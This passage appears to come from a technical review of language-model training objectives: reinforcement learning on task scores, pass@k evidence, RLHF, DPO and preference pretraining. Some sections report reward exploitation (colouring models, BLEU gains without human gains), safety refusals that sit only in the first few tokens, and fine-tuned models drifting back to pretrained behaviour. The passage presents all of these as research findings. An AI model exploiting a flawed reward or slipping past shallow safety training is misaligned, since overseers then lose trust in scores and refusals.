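Suppose a model has two equally likely plans and gives a sentence probability 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other, so it writes the sentence half the time. A second model gives the sentence probability 0.4 under both plans, so it writes it only 40% of the time. The standard loss is still lower for the second model (0.92, against 1.20 for the first), while the new loss is lower for the first (0.69, against 0.92 for the second).

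Najafgholizadeh fine-tuned one copy of LLaDA on the new loss and another on the standard loss, each using about 0.002% of LLaDA's pretraining compute. The table shows how unlikely each copy's continuations of web texts were under another language model, in nats per token, after adjusting for differences in variety. Lower values are better.

| Passes per 32-token block | Original | More standard training | New loss |
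|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.72 | 5.69 | 5.17 |
| 16 | 5.02 | 4.83 | 4.38 |
| 32 | 4.48 | Not measured | Not measured |

With the new loss, 16 passes gave slightly better text than the original model's 32. Two AI raters preferred the new text in about 70% of pairs. But 8 passes still gave worse text than the original's 16, and a smaller model showed no benefit on school mathematics. LLaDA was a diffusion model from the start, so it is unclear whether a converted model would gain as much.

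This experiment does separate the effect of the objective from that of extra training. A smaller experiment, with a 110-million-parameter model, shows that the standard loss can be a misleading guide to the quality of generated text. More training with the standard loss lowered the model's perplexity on real text from 23.0 to 22.4 but worsened the text it generated in 8 and 16 passes. Training with the new loss raised perplexity on real text to 24.5 but improved the generated text.

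In tests on a very small model, the new loss worked only when it was introduced after standard training. Using it from the beginning gave worse results than standard training with the same compute, partly because evaluating many plans for each text allowed only one twenty-fifth as many updates. Once the model had learned to predict hidden tokens through standard training, the new loss improved it more than four times as much as an equal amount of further standard training.

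## Training a finished model on its task's own score

Most tasks have a score for finished outputs, such as whether a program passes its tests or a calculation gives the right answer. Reinforcement learning can train a model on that score directly, but only if the model already produces some good outputs, so developers use it after ordinary pretraining. The training can raise the score a lot, but a higher score doesn't necessarily mean better outputs. When Google tuned a translation system this way in 2016, its automatic score rose but human raters noticed no improvement. For language models that solve math and coding problems, researchers disagree about whether this training adds new abilities or only makes the model more reliable at what it could already do occasionally. The latest evidence suggests that it mainly improves reliability, and that trained models become able to solve a few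 new problems but can no longer solve a few others.

### Scores that have no useful gradient

A task's score changes only when the model's output text changes, so its gradient with respect to the model's weights is zero almost everywhere. Suppose a model answers "What is 7 × 8?" with "54". A tiny change in a weight might raise the probability of "56" from 0.020 to 0.021, but the model would still answer "54" and score zero. The score may also come from a compiler or a person pressing a button, and there is no way to compute a gradient through either.

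The average score does change smoothly. If the model gives output y the probability p(y), and y scores R(y), the expected score is

J = Σ p(y) R(y),

summed over all possible outputs. In the example, J rises from 0.020 to 0.021 along with the probability of "56". Only p depends on the weights, so the gradient of J is Σ R(y) ∇p(y). This sum has far too many terms to calculate, but the identity ∇p = p ∇log p turns it into an average over the model's own outputs:

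∇J = Σ p(y) R(y) ∇log p(y).

The training program can estimate this average by sampling. It has the model write some outputs, scores them, and computes how to change the weights to make each one more likely. It then moves the weights in those directions, in proportion to the scores. This estimate is called the *policy gradient*, and it requires only a numerical score for each output.

The estimate is noisy, partly because every output with a positive score gets a push upwards, including poor ones. Developers therefore subtract a baseline b, such as the average score of other outputs for the same input. Outputs that beat the baseline become more likely and the rest less likely. The baseline doesn't bias the estimate, because its average contribution is

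Σ p(y) b ∇log p(y) = b ∇Σ p(y) = 0,

since probabilities always add up to 1.

### Why the model must already succeed sometimes

GRPO, a popular algorithm for language models, samples a group of answers to each problem and gives each answer an "advantage", which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If every answer is wrong, every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that such a problem contributes nothing to training on the reward.

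If the model solves a problem 2% of the time and the program samples eight answers, all eight are wrong with probability 0.98⁸, or about 85%, so roughly one group in seven provides something to learn from. At a success rate of one in a million, the program would need 125,000 groups on average to get one correct answer. A network with random weights would do far worse, which is why there are hardly any from-scratch baselines for this kind of training.

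*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints from various points in pretraining. Checkpoints that could solve more problems within several attempts before reinforcement learning generally did better after it. *CoScale-RL* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a single problem it could not solve, about joining the corners of a 24-sided figure. Fine-tuning first raised the model's success rate to about 2%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to over 80%. Each update used 512 sampled answers, so about ten would have been correct at the start of reinforcement learning.

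### Better translation scores, same human ratings

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes an early large-scale use of this method. Google's researchers first trained a network with log loss on 36 million pairs of English and French sentences, which took about six days on 96 GPUs. They then trained it for about three more days to improve a score for whole translations.

The usual measure, BLEU, compares a translation with a human reference by counting matching runs of words. It works poorly on single sentences, so the researchers used a variant as the reward. For example, the reference "I really like chocolate" contains ten runs of one to four words. The output "I like chocolate" contains six, four of which also appear in the reference: "I", "like", "chocolate" and "like chocolate". The reward is the smaller of 4/10 and 4/6, which is 0.4. The baseline was the average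 reward of 15 sampled translations, and the researchers kept a small amount of log loss in the objective to keep training stable.

Reward tuning raised the average BLEU score of eight English-to-French models from 38.95 to 39.92. For English to German, the score fell from 24.67 to 24.60, although it had risen by about 0.4 on development data. Part of the French gain could also be achieved without retraining, by adjusting the search for translations to allow for sentence length and untranslated words. On development data, reward tuning added 1.7 points with a basic search for the most probable translation, but only 0.8 points with the adjusted search.

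The researchers then combined the eight French models, and together these scored 40.35 BLEU before reward tuning and 41.16 after. Human raters gave the two versions 4.46 and 4.44 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 4.82 for human translations. The test covered only 500 sentences, and raters may not notice a gain of 0.8 BLEU points, so the ratings don't prove the tuning was useless. But the researchers came to doubt that they had improved anything except BLEU, and they left reward tuning out of their experiments on Google's production data.

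### Object detectors trained on the detection score

Pinto, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2023) used the same two stages for images in *Tuning computer vision models with task rewards* and got much larger gains. In object detection, a model draws a box around each object in a photo and names the object. Their model outputs the boxes as a sequence of tokens, and pretraining with log loss teaches it to imitate the annotators' lists of boxes. But log loss doesn't measure how many objects the model finds, and models trained this way tend to list too few boxes.

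For the second stage, the reward was the number of objects found, minus 0.3 for each duplicate box. The model produced two sets of boxes per photo, one to learn from and one as the baseline. Average recall, the share of objects found, rose from 54.4% to 68.4%.

The main detection benchmark, mean average precision (mAP), also depends on how well the model's confidence values separate correct boxes from incorrect ones. It is calculated over a whole test set and can't be split into scores for single photos. Pinto and colleagues therefore rewarded a refined version of recall and trained the confidence values separately with an ordinary loss, so the improvement in mAP isn't entirely due to reinforcement learning. The table shows their results on several tasks.

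| Task | Measure | Before | After | Steps of reward tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection | Average recall | 54.4 | 68.4 | 100,000 |
| Object detection | mAP | 39.2 | 54.3 | 100,000 |
| Dividing a photo into labelled objects | Panoptic quality | 43.1 | 46.1 | 30,000 |
| Captioning, smaller model | CIDEr (similarity to human captions) | 120.0 | 134.5 | 10,000 |
| Colouring grey photos | Share of vivid pixels | 0.46 | 0.97 | 1,000 |

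An earlier detector of the same size, which used hand-designed tricks to make it list more boxes, reached an mAP of 47.1. Most of the gain from reward training came early, with mAP passing 52 after 20,000 steps. The 100,000 steps of reward training followed 410,000 steps of log-loss training, but they took a larger share of the compute than the step counts suggest, because most of the earlier steps used images with a quarter as many pixels. Pinto and colleagues thought training on the reward from scratch was most likely infeasible, and they don't report a control with 100,000 more steps of log-loss training.

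The researchers didn't use human raters either. That matters more for colouring than for detection, where people have marked the correct boxes. The colour reward measures only how vivid and varied the colours are, so purple grass could score as well as green. The researchers stopped training after 1,000 steps and their examples look good, but they warn that a model may exploit weaknesses in any reward.

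Tuning raised the share of the captioning model's captions that scored above 125 from less than 5% to more than half. Yet when each model wrote more than 100 captions for the same photo, the original model's best caption scored higher than the tuned model's best. The original model could already write excellent captions, but it rarely did, and its own probabilities didn't help to find them. Even the most probable of 10,000 captions scored much worse than the tuned model's.

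### The best model under a KL penalty

To limit the damage from a flawed reward, developers often add a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving its output probabilities away from the base model's. The objective becomes

J = Σ p(y) R(y) − β Σ p(y) log(p(y)/p₀(y)),

where p₀ is the base model and β is the penalty weight. To find the best p, define a new distribution

p\*(y) = p₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

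where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for R(y) and substituting it into the objective gives

J = β log Z − β Σ p(y) log(p(y)/p\*(y)).

The first term doesn't depend on p. The sum in the second is never negative and is zero only when p equals p\*. The best model is therefore p\*, which is the base model with each probability multiplied by exp(reward/penalty weight) and then rescaled.

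Suppose the correct answer to a problem has a base probability of 0.02 and earns a reward of 1, wrong answers earn 0, and β is 0.25. The multiplier for the correct answer is exp(4), or 54.6, so its new probability is

0.02 × 54.6 / (0.02 × 54.6 + 0.98) ≈ 0.53.

The table gives the result for other base probabilities and for a weaker penalty.

| Base probability of the correct answer | Optimum with β = 0.25 | Optimum with β = 0.1 |
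|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | Over 0.999 |
| 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.998 |
| 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

No reward, however large, can raise the probability of an answer that starts at zero. But language models give every possible text at least a tiny probability, so in principle a weak enough penalty would make any correct answer likely. In practice, the training program can reward an answer only after sampling it, which may never happen if the answer is very unlikely.

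The formula also implies that a model trained on a perfectly accurate reward solves every problem at least as often as before, but the measurements on reasoning problems contradict this.

### Many attempts at the same problem

In mathematics and programming, a computer can check a final answer or run tests, so the reward needs neither a reference text nor a model of human preferences. To find out whether such training adds abilities, researchers use *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

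pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

At p = 0.02, one attempt succeeds 2% of the time, but 100 attempts succeed at least once about 87% of the time. In practice, researchers sample n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k contains at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If reinforcement learning taught a model to solve new kinds of problem, it should raise pass@k even for large k. If it only made known solutions more likely, the base model should catch up when given enough attempts.

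Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that base models caught up with the trained ones, and usually overtook them, in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The table shows, in percentages, how the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's results changed as they trained it on competition mathematics.

| Training steps | Training problems: pass@1 | Training problems: pass@256 | New problems: pass@1 | New problems: pass@256 |
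|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The same base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once, and a version that another group trained with reinforcement learning solved 19 of those 23. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base model's results. Yue and colleagues read its correct answers to 25 school problems that it rarely got right, and for 24 of them, at least one answer used sound reasoning. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts per problem (k).

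*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found the same pattern on easier problems. After training, a small Qwen model solved 29 school problems it had previously got wrong, but the base model could already solve all 29 within 64 attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that pass@1 for a 14-billion-parameter model rose by 2.1 points while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. Those percentages match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the fall may reflect a single problem.

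How useful a high pass@k is depends on whether the user can check the answers. A programmer with good tests can run a model 100 times and keep the program that works. A student who can't check the answers gets far more from a model that is right 53% of the time than from one that is right 2% of the time, even if both have a high pass@k.

### Longer training and outside help

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that their models hadn't trained for long enough. According to *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a project called ProRL showed that reasoning can keep improving over thousands of steps of reinforcement learning. But *BroRL* (2025) reports that a later version of ProRL's model stopped improving after 3,000 steps, then improved again in mathematics, code and puzzles when researchers sampled 512 answers per problem instead of 16. This makes sense because, at a success rate of 0.2%, a group of 16 answers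 has only a 3% chance of including a correct one, while a group of 512 has a 64% chance. Still, higher scores alone don't show that the model could solve problems its base model never could.

More training on the same problems can also make a model less likely to solve a problem when given many attempts. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), going from 5 to 20 passes through the training problems raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

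The effect may also depend on the starting checkpoint. When *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretraining checkpoint, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose on school mathematics. When the checkpoint had first undergone supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning only made existing solutions more likely. However, a base model may need more than 32 attempts to catch up.

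Cai and colleagues got the largest gains at high k by adding solutions from a teacher model. In each of three rounds, they looked for problems at the edge of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, fine-tuned it on about 20 teacher-written solutions, and then used ordinary reinforcement learning. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, compared with a fall of 0.5 points for reinforcement learning alone. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 cases in which a base model had failed all 256 attempts, but failed 38 that the base models had solved, leaving 350 unsolved.

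These results fit the formula well, because the teacher's solutions raise the probability of answers that the model would otherwise almost never sample, but they don't show that the reward alone can do this. The effect of reinforcement learning alone also varied widely around its average. On the 2025 AIME, reinforcement learning raised one Qwen model's pass@256 from 12.2% to 36.7%, while on an easier test it lowered a Llama model's from 73.6% to 55.4%. Some of the starting scores are suspiciously low. DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter reasoning model solved none of the 2024 AIME problems at the first attempt, which may have been due to formatting errors or a limit on answer length, and a few teacher solutions could have fixed either problem.

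### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that training can raise the chance of a correct answer to one problem without affecting any other. In a real network, all problems share the same weights. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) works out possible consequences of this sharing by assuming that a model has a fixed set of strategies and uses them in the same proportions on every problem.

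Suppose 90% of problems can be solved only with algebra and 10% only with geometry, and the model chooses each method half the time, so it has a 50% chance of solving any problem in one attempt. Algebra earns more reward on average, so training makes it more common. Once the model uses algebra 99.9% of the time, its pass@1 has risen from 50% to about 90%. But with 100 attempts per problem, the base model solves nearly every problem, while the trained model solves only about 10% of the geometry problems and about 91% of all problems.

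Liu proves that if each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any rise in pass@1 must make at least one problem harder for the model. If the hardest problems can also be solved only by strategies with below-average success, the base model is certain to overtake the trained model in pass@k at large k. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, pass@1 can rise without making any problem harder.

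The proof is sound, but Liu's conclusion that reinforcement learning can't widen what a model can solve depends heavily on its assumptions. A model that learned to recognise geometry problems could use algebra on other problems and lose nothing. Real models adapt their method to the problem, at least partly. Training might also combine old steps into a strategy that wasn't in the original set.

Actual training also differs from the formula in simpler ways. It uses small groups of samples and stops well before reaching an optimum, and many developers leave out the KL penalty. Including the penalty doesn't reliably protect rare solutions. When Yue and colleagues added a weak one, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 was much lower than without it.

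### Gains and losses on individual problems

In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) ran the most careful test so far of whether the published crossings were statistically reliable. Four of the models that Yue and colleagues had relied on fell behind their base models at between 25 and 74 attempts. But for three of them the later deficit could be due to chance, and the fourth result was no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests. There may still have been a loss, since small differences at high k can take thousands of problems to detect.

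The limit on answer length also affects the result. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out of space in 31% of its answers, compared with 12% for its trained version, DeepScaleR, and DeepScaleR stayed ahead at every k. When Yang raised the limit to 32,000 tokens on the same 1,000 problems, DeepScaleR clearly fell behind at high k. The shorter limit had hidden this loss by cutting off more of the base model's answers.

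Yang then tested four trained models, including ProRL's, on 1,060 competition problems that were not in DeepScaleR's training data, with 128 attempts at each problem and the longer limit. The first two columns of figures show differences from the base model in percentage points. The last two show numbers of problems, and the counts of newly solved problems are derived from Yang's other figures.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@128 | Newly solved | No longer solved |
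|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | 12 | 33 |
| ProRL, 1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | 11 | 33 |
| AceReason, 7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | 22 | 14 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | 21 | 22 |

Both smaller models show a statistically reliable loss at 128 attempts, and neither larger model does. Some of the changes on individual problems are due to luck. A base model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average will fail all 128 attempts about half the time, and the problem may then look newly solved. But such luck doesn't systematically favour either model, so it shouldn't bias the overall difference.

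Reinforcement learning can have opposite effects on problems that a model initially solves equally often. The base model for ProRL solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and never solved the other. Averaged over these two problems, pass@1 rose from 11% to 41%, while pass@128 fell from 100% to 50%.

On most of the problems they could no longer solve, the smaller models had become stuck on a wrong answer. Over 99% of the attempts finished normally, and on average more than half gave the same wrong answer. For nine such problems from an earlier test of ProRL, Yang gave the trained model the beginning of a correct solution by the base model. Even with the first 4,096 tokens of that solution, the trained model reached the right answer only 17% of the time.

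This could happen if training also makes the model's most common answers more common, whether or not they are right. Suppose the correct answer to each of two problems has a probability of 10%. On the first problem, a single wrong answer has the other 90%. On the second, 90 wrong answers have 1% each. Squaring all the probabilities and rescaling them lowers the correct answer to 1.2% on the first problem but raises it to 53% on the second. The reward should counteract the drop on the first problem, but only if training samples the correct answer often enough.

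Yang also trained several versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested them with up to 4,096 attempts at each of 3,000 problems. Four versions trained with reinforcement learning fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and solved 10 to 17 fewer problems by the final attempt, although the gap was clearly reliable for only one of them. A version fine-tuned on written solutions solved 24 more problems than the base model. But its pass@1 rose by only 12 points, compared with 23 for one of the reinforcement learning versions, and the written solutions gave it information that the others didn't have.

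On this evidence, Yue and colleagues were right that most of the improvement comes from solutions the base model could already find, but reinforcement learning doesn't always shrink the range of problems a model can solve. Longer training doesn't reliably prevent that shrinkage, since ProRL's model trained for thousands of steps and still lost more competition problems than it gained. ProRL's training also covered other subjects, where the balance of gains and losses may be different. The models in Yang's tests had at most 32 billion parameters, and the controlled runs lasted only about 100 updates, so the balance could also be different for much larger models with far more reinforcement learning.

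## Human preferences added after pretraining or built into it

A program can check whether a calculation is right, but not whether a summary is useful or a joke is cruel, so developers train models for such tasks on people's judgements. OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT this way in 2022. The conversion took about 1.6% as much compute as pretraining, and people strongly preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's. Later measurements suggest that such training can leave much of the base model's behaviour in place, so several groups have tried building preferences into pretraining instead. In small models this often works better than adding them afterwards, but one recent experiment got nearly the same benefit from a very short stage at the end of pretraining. Most of these experiments changed the training data and kept next-token prediction as the loss, so they are only indirect evidence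 about when to change the loss.

### From rankings to a reward

GPT-3 learned to continue web pages, which is often not what its users want. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece. InstructGPT wrote the story, whereas GPT-3 responded with three more writing exercises, which would be a reasonable continuation if the request were part of a worksheet.

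About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 of these demonstrations, still using log loss. The contractors also ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers trained a *reward model* to predict these rankings, then used reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

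The reward model was a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with a new output layer that gives each answer a single score, r. If a contractor preferred answer w to answer l, the loss for that pair is

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The loss for a prompt is the average loss over every pair in the ranking, so a ranking of nine answers provides 36 comparisons. The loss for a pair is 0.31 if the preferred answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, and 1.31 if the scores are reversed.

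This is log loss again, applied to predicting which answer a person will prefer. Suppose four out of five contractors prefer answer A to answer B. The expected loss is lowest when A's score is ln 4, or about 1.4, higher than B's, because σ(1.4) is about 0.8. The gap is therefore smaller when people disagree more. Contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The reward model predicted the preferences of the contractors who supplied its training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other contractors with 69.6%.

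In the last stage, the researchers maximised

J = average of [r(y) − β log(p(y)/p₀(y))] + γ × average of log p(pretraining text),

where y is an answer the model has just written and p₀ is the model fine-tuned on demonstrations. The β term is the usual KL penalty. The γ term is ordinary next-token prediction on GPT-3's original training data, which the researchers added after they noticed that reward training was damaging other skills.

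### What InstructGPT gained and lost

Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt also contained examples of good answers. They also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should use only the text provided, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

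These results show that InstructGPT is much better at following instructions, but alignment with human intentions involves more than that. When the prompt asked for respectful text, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request it had no advantage, and when the prompt asked for biased and offensive text, its outputs were much more toxic than GPT-3's. This is to be expected from a model trained to follow instructions, since the contractors who ranked answers had put helpfulness to the user first.

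The final training took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's pretraining. Fine-tuning on demonstrations alone took 4.9, or 0.13% of the pretraining compute. These figures exclude the contractors' work. As is usual with reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues had no baseline trained from scratch.

The table shows what happened to the 175-billion-parameter model's other skills, measured with worked examples in the prompt. Higher is better.

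| Test | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | Reward training | Reward training with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reading with calculation (DROP) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Reward training alone made the model much worse at reading comprehension and translation. Adding pretraining text reversed most of that loss without making contractors like the answers less. It helped less when the prompt contained no examples. In that setting, reward training alone lowered the DROP score from 27.5 to 13.1, and adding pretraining text raised it only to 15.2. In a longer run with the 1.3-billion-parameter model, both reading scores started above GPT-3's and gradually fell below them, even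 with the pretraining text.

A stronger KL penalty didn't work as a substitute for the γ term. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, Ouyang and colleagues raised β to 100 times its normal value, which greatly reduced the reward but didn't restore the reading scores. A likely reason is that the KL penalty applies only to the model's answers to the training prompts. It doesn't directly penalize the model for getting worse at, say, translating French news, whereas the γ term covers all the kinds of text in pretraining.

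The researchers used eight pretraining examples for each answer the model wrote, which doubled the training time. Protecting the old skills therefore probably took about half of the compute in the 1.6% figure.

### Changes concentrated in the opening words

Contractors' ratings don't show how much of the model's behaviour has changed. Qi, Panda and colleagues examined this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) for safety training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. They tested chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma on 330 such requests. Llama 2's answers opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96% of cases, and Gemma's opened with "I am unable" in 97%.

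The researchers then took a set of harmful answers and calculated, at each token, the KL divergence between the chat model's probabilities and the base model's. Suppose the base model gives a refusing first word a probability of 0.05 and the chat model gives it 0.95. Treating all other words as one alternative, the divergence is

0.95 ln(0.95/0.05) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.95) ≈ 2.65 nats.

If one model gives a later word a probability of 0.50 and the other gives it 0.55, the divergence there is only 0.005. The measured divergences followed this general pattern and were far higher at the first few tokens than later on.

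Such a small change can be enough because the base models already had most of the skill needed to refuse. When researchers started the answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the Llama 2 base model's rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, and Gemma's from 85.4% to 1.0%. Pretraining had taught both models how a refusal normally continues, so safety training mainly had to make them start one.

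Qi and colleagues point out that the usual training objectives don't require a model to do more than refuse at the start of an answer. People who write demonstrations naturally refuse in the first sentence, not halfway through an answer. Reinforcement learning scores only what the model writes, so once the model opens nearly all its answers to harmful requests with a refusal, it rarely produces other kinds of answers to learn from.

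The shallowness comes from the training examples at least as much as from the late timing. When Qi and colleagues added examples in which an answer starts badly and then turns into a refusal, the change reached later tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* also reports a larger effect from late training, using a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on ranked answers without a separate reward model.

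DPO starts from the formula for the best model under a KL penalty, rearranged to give the reward:

R(y) = β log(p(y)/p₀(y)) + β log Z.

Two answers to the same prompt have the same Z, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting this difference into the reward model's loss gives

DPO loss = −log σ(β log(p(w)/p₀(w)) − β log(p(l)/p₀(l))).

Training therefore raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model.

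*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that trains in stages. The researchers measured how strongly each version suppressed the tokens of 200 rejected answers, up to position 128. Across three models, the staged version's total effect was about three times as large. Its average suppression between positions 20 and 100 was 9.0, which is 2.7 times the 3.3 for standard DPO. Because this increase is close to the overall one, staging seems to have strengthened suppression throughout the answer rather than shifting it towards later tokens.

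A model's output probabilities may also understate what it has learned. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that aligned models carry strong internal signals of harmfulness even deep into a reply. These signals were hard to read at ordinary words but became clear when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and grew clearer as the reply got longer. A model may therefore still detect harmful text at points where its output probabilities have hardly changed.

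### Drift back towards pretrained behaviour

Later training, even for an unrelated purpose, may also undo a change made after pretraining. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that fine-tuned models tend to return to their pretrained behaviour, a tendency it calls "elasticity".

One of their experiments tests whether it is easier to move a model back to an earlier checkpoint than forward to a later one. The researchers fine-tuned Llama models on three equal portions of a dataset and saved a checkpoint after each. They then trained earlier checkpoints on text generated by later ones, and later checkpoints on text generated by earlier ones. Training backwards gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons. For Llama 2 7B on a set of general instructions, the loss was 0.167 going from the third checkpoint to the first and 0.235 going from the first to the third.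 Other gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

The results are strikingly consistent, but the test is flawed because log loss depends on how predictable a text is as well as on how far the model has to move. If the earlier checkpoints wrote more predictable text, training on it would give a lower loss even without any pull towards the pretrained model.

In another experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews, then on a much smaller number of negative ones. Models with more positive training began with better scores but fell faster and ended up lower. The decline then slowed, which the researchers attribute to the models nearing their pretrained behaviour. They found the same pattern for the safety of conversations. Scores also fell faster at first in larger models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in checkpoints with more pretraining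 (2 to 3 trillion tokens).

If that trend continues, late changes will be less durable in the largest models, which have had far more pretraining than the models in this experiment. But training on negative reviews directly opposed the earlier training, so the experiment can't clearly distinguish a return to pretrained behaviour from ordinary learning. Further training on neutral data would be a better test.

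Ji and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation that treats a language model as a program for compressing text. If a model compresses a large dataset and a small one, and a little new data is then added, its compression of each dataset gets worse at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. With 1 trillion tokens of pretraining data and 1 billion tokens of preference data, the fit to the preference data would deteriorate roughly 1,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches more.

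The theorem describes a model fitted to all the data at once, but real training happens in stages, and the most recent data can have an influence much larger than its share of the total. InstructGPT's demonstrations and rankings were tiny compared with GPT-3's training data, yet they greatly changed how it answered. The researchers say the theorem's main limitation is its assumption about how the probabilities of different texts are distributed.

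### Marking good and bad sentences during pretraining

If late changes are fragile, a developer could try to introduce preferences from the first step. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared the two approaches directly. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens to avoid offensive text, personal information or badly formatted Python code. For each task, they used an automatic scorer in place of human judgement.

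Their most successful method puts a marker before every sentence, or before every line of code. One marker means that the text scored well and the other that it scored badly. The model then trains on the marked text with ordinary next-token prediction, so its loss for each sentence is

−log p(marker | earlier text) − log p(sentence | marker, earlier text).

The model still learns from offensive sentences, but it learns that they follow the "bad" marker. To generate text, the user starts with the "good" marker. Filtering, by contrast, removes low-scoring documents, along with whatever else the model could have learned from them.

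With the markers, the average toxicity score of generated text fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011, a 13-fold reduction. The models predicted the last word of a passage as well as ordinary models did and, after fine-tuning, matched them on a set of language-understanding tests. Their text was slightly less varied, and they did worse on programming problems.

Korbak and colleagues also tried three methods that change the loss:

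- *Unlikelihood training* lowers the probability of every token in a badly scoring sentence. It worked well against toxicity but did little for the other two tasks, and the toxicity model became very poor at predicting last words. Offensive sentences consist mostly of ordinary words, which may be why punishing all of them did so much harm.
- *Reward-weighted regression* multiplies each sentence's log loss by exp(score/β), so good sentences count for more.
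- *Advantage-weighted regression* does the same after subtracting the score that the model expected.

The two weighted methods reduced unwanted text only slightly and made the models noticeably less capable. This is surprising in theory, because the optimum of reward-weighted regression has the same form as the KL-penalised optimum, with the distribution of the training text in place of the base model. But a small model trained in one short run ends up far from that optimum.

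To compare early and late training, the researchers switched ordinary models to the marker method after 50% or 90% of pretraining, so all models trained on the same total number of tokens. The table shows the results for personal information, where lower is better.

| Share of training with markers | Tokens with markers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.3 billion | 0.0013 |
| Last 50% | 1.7 billion | 0.0018 |
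| Last 10% | 0.3 billion | 0.0023 |

The results for toxicity were similar, and the models trained with markers throughout were also harder to provoke into unwanted output. Late training was clearly worse on these two tasks, even though the late stages were much longer than InstructGPT's. However, the late models also saw less marked text, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of quantity. The same problem arises with infilling, where a model that learned late needed almost as much rearranged text as one that learned from the start.

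The comparison also leaves out reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the method OpenAI used for InstructGPT. Korbak and colleagues tried it but dropped it because the results weren't competitive with supervised fine-tuning. Their models were less than a tenth the size of the smallest InstructGPT and may have been too weak for the method to work well.

### Rewriting harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried a more elaborate version on 1.7-billion-parameter models with a 600-billion-token dataset. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and had another language model rewrite the moderately harmful pages with explanation and context. For example, a page about postcards of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. The most harmful pages became dialogues in which someone politely refuses a request, or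 short texts about the ethics of the subject.

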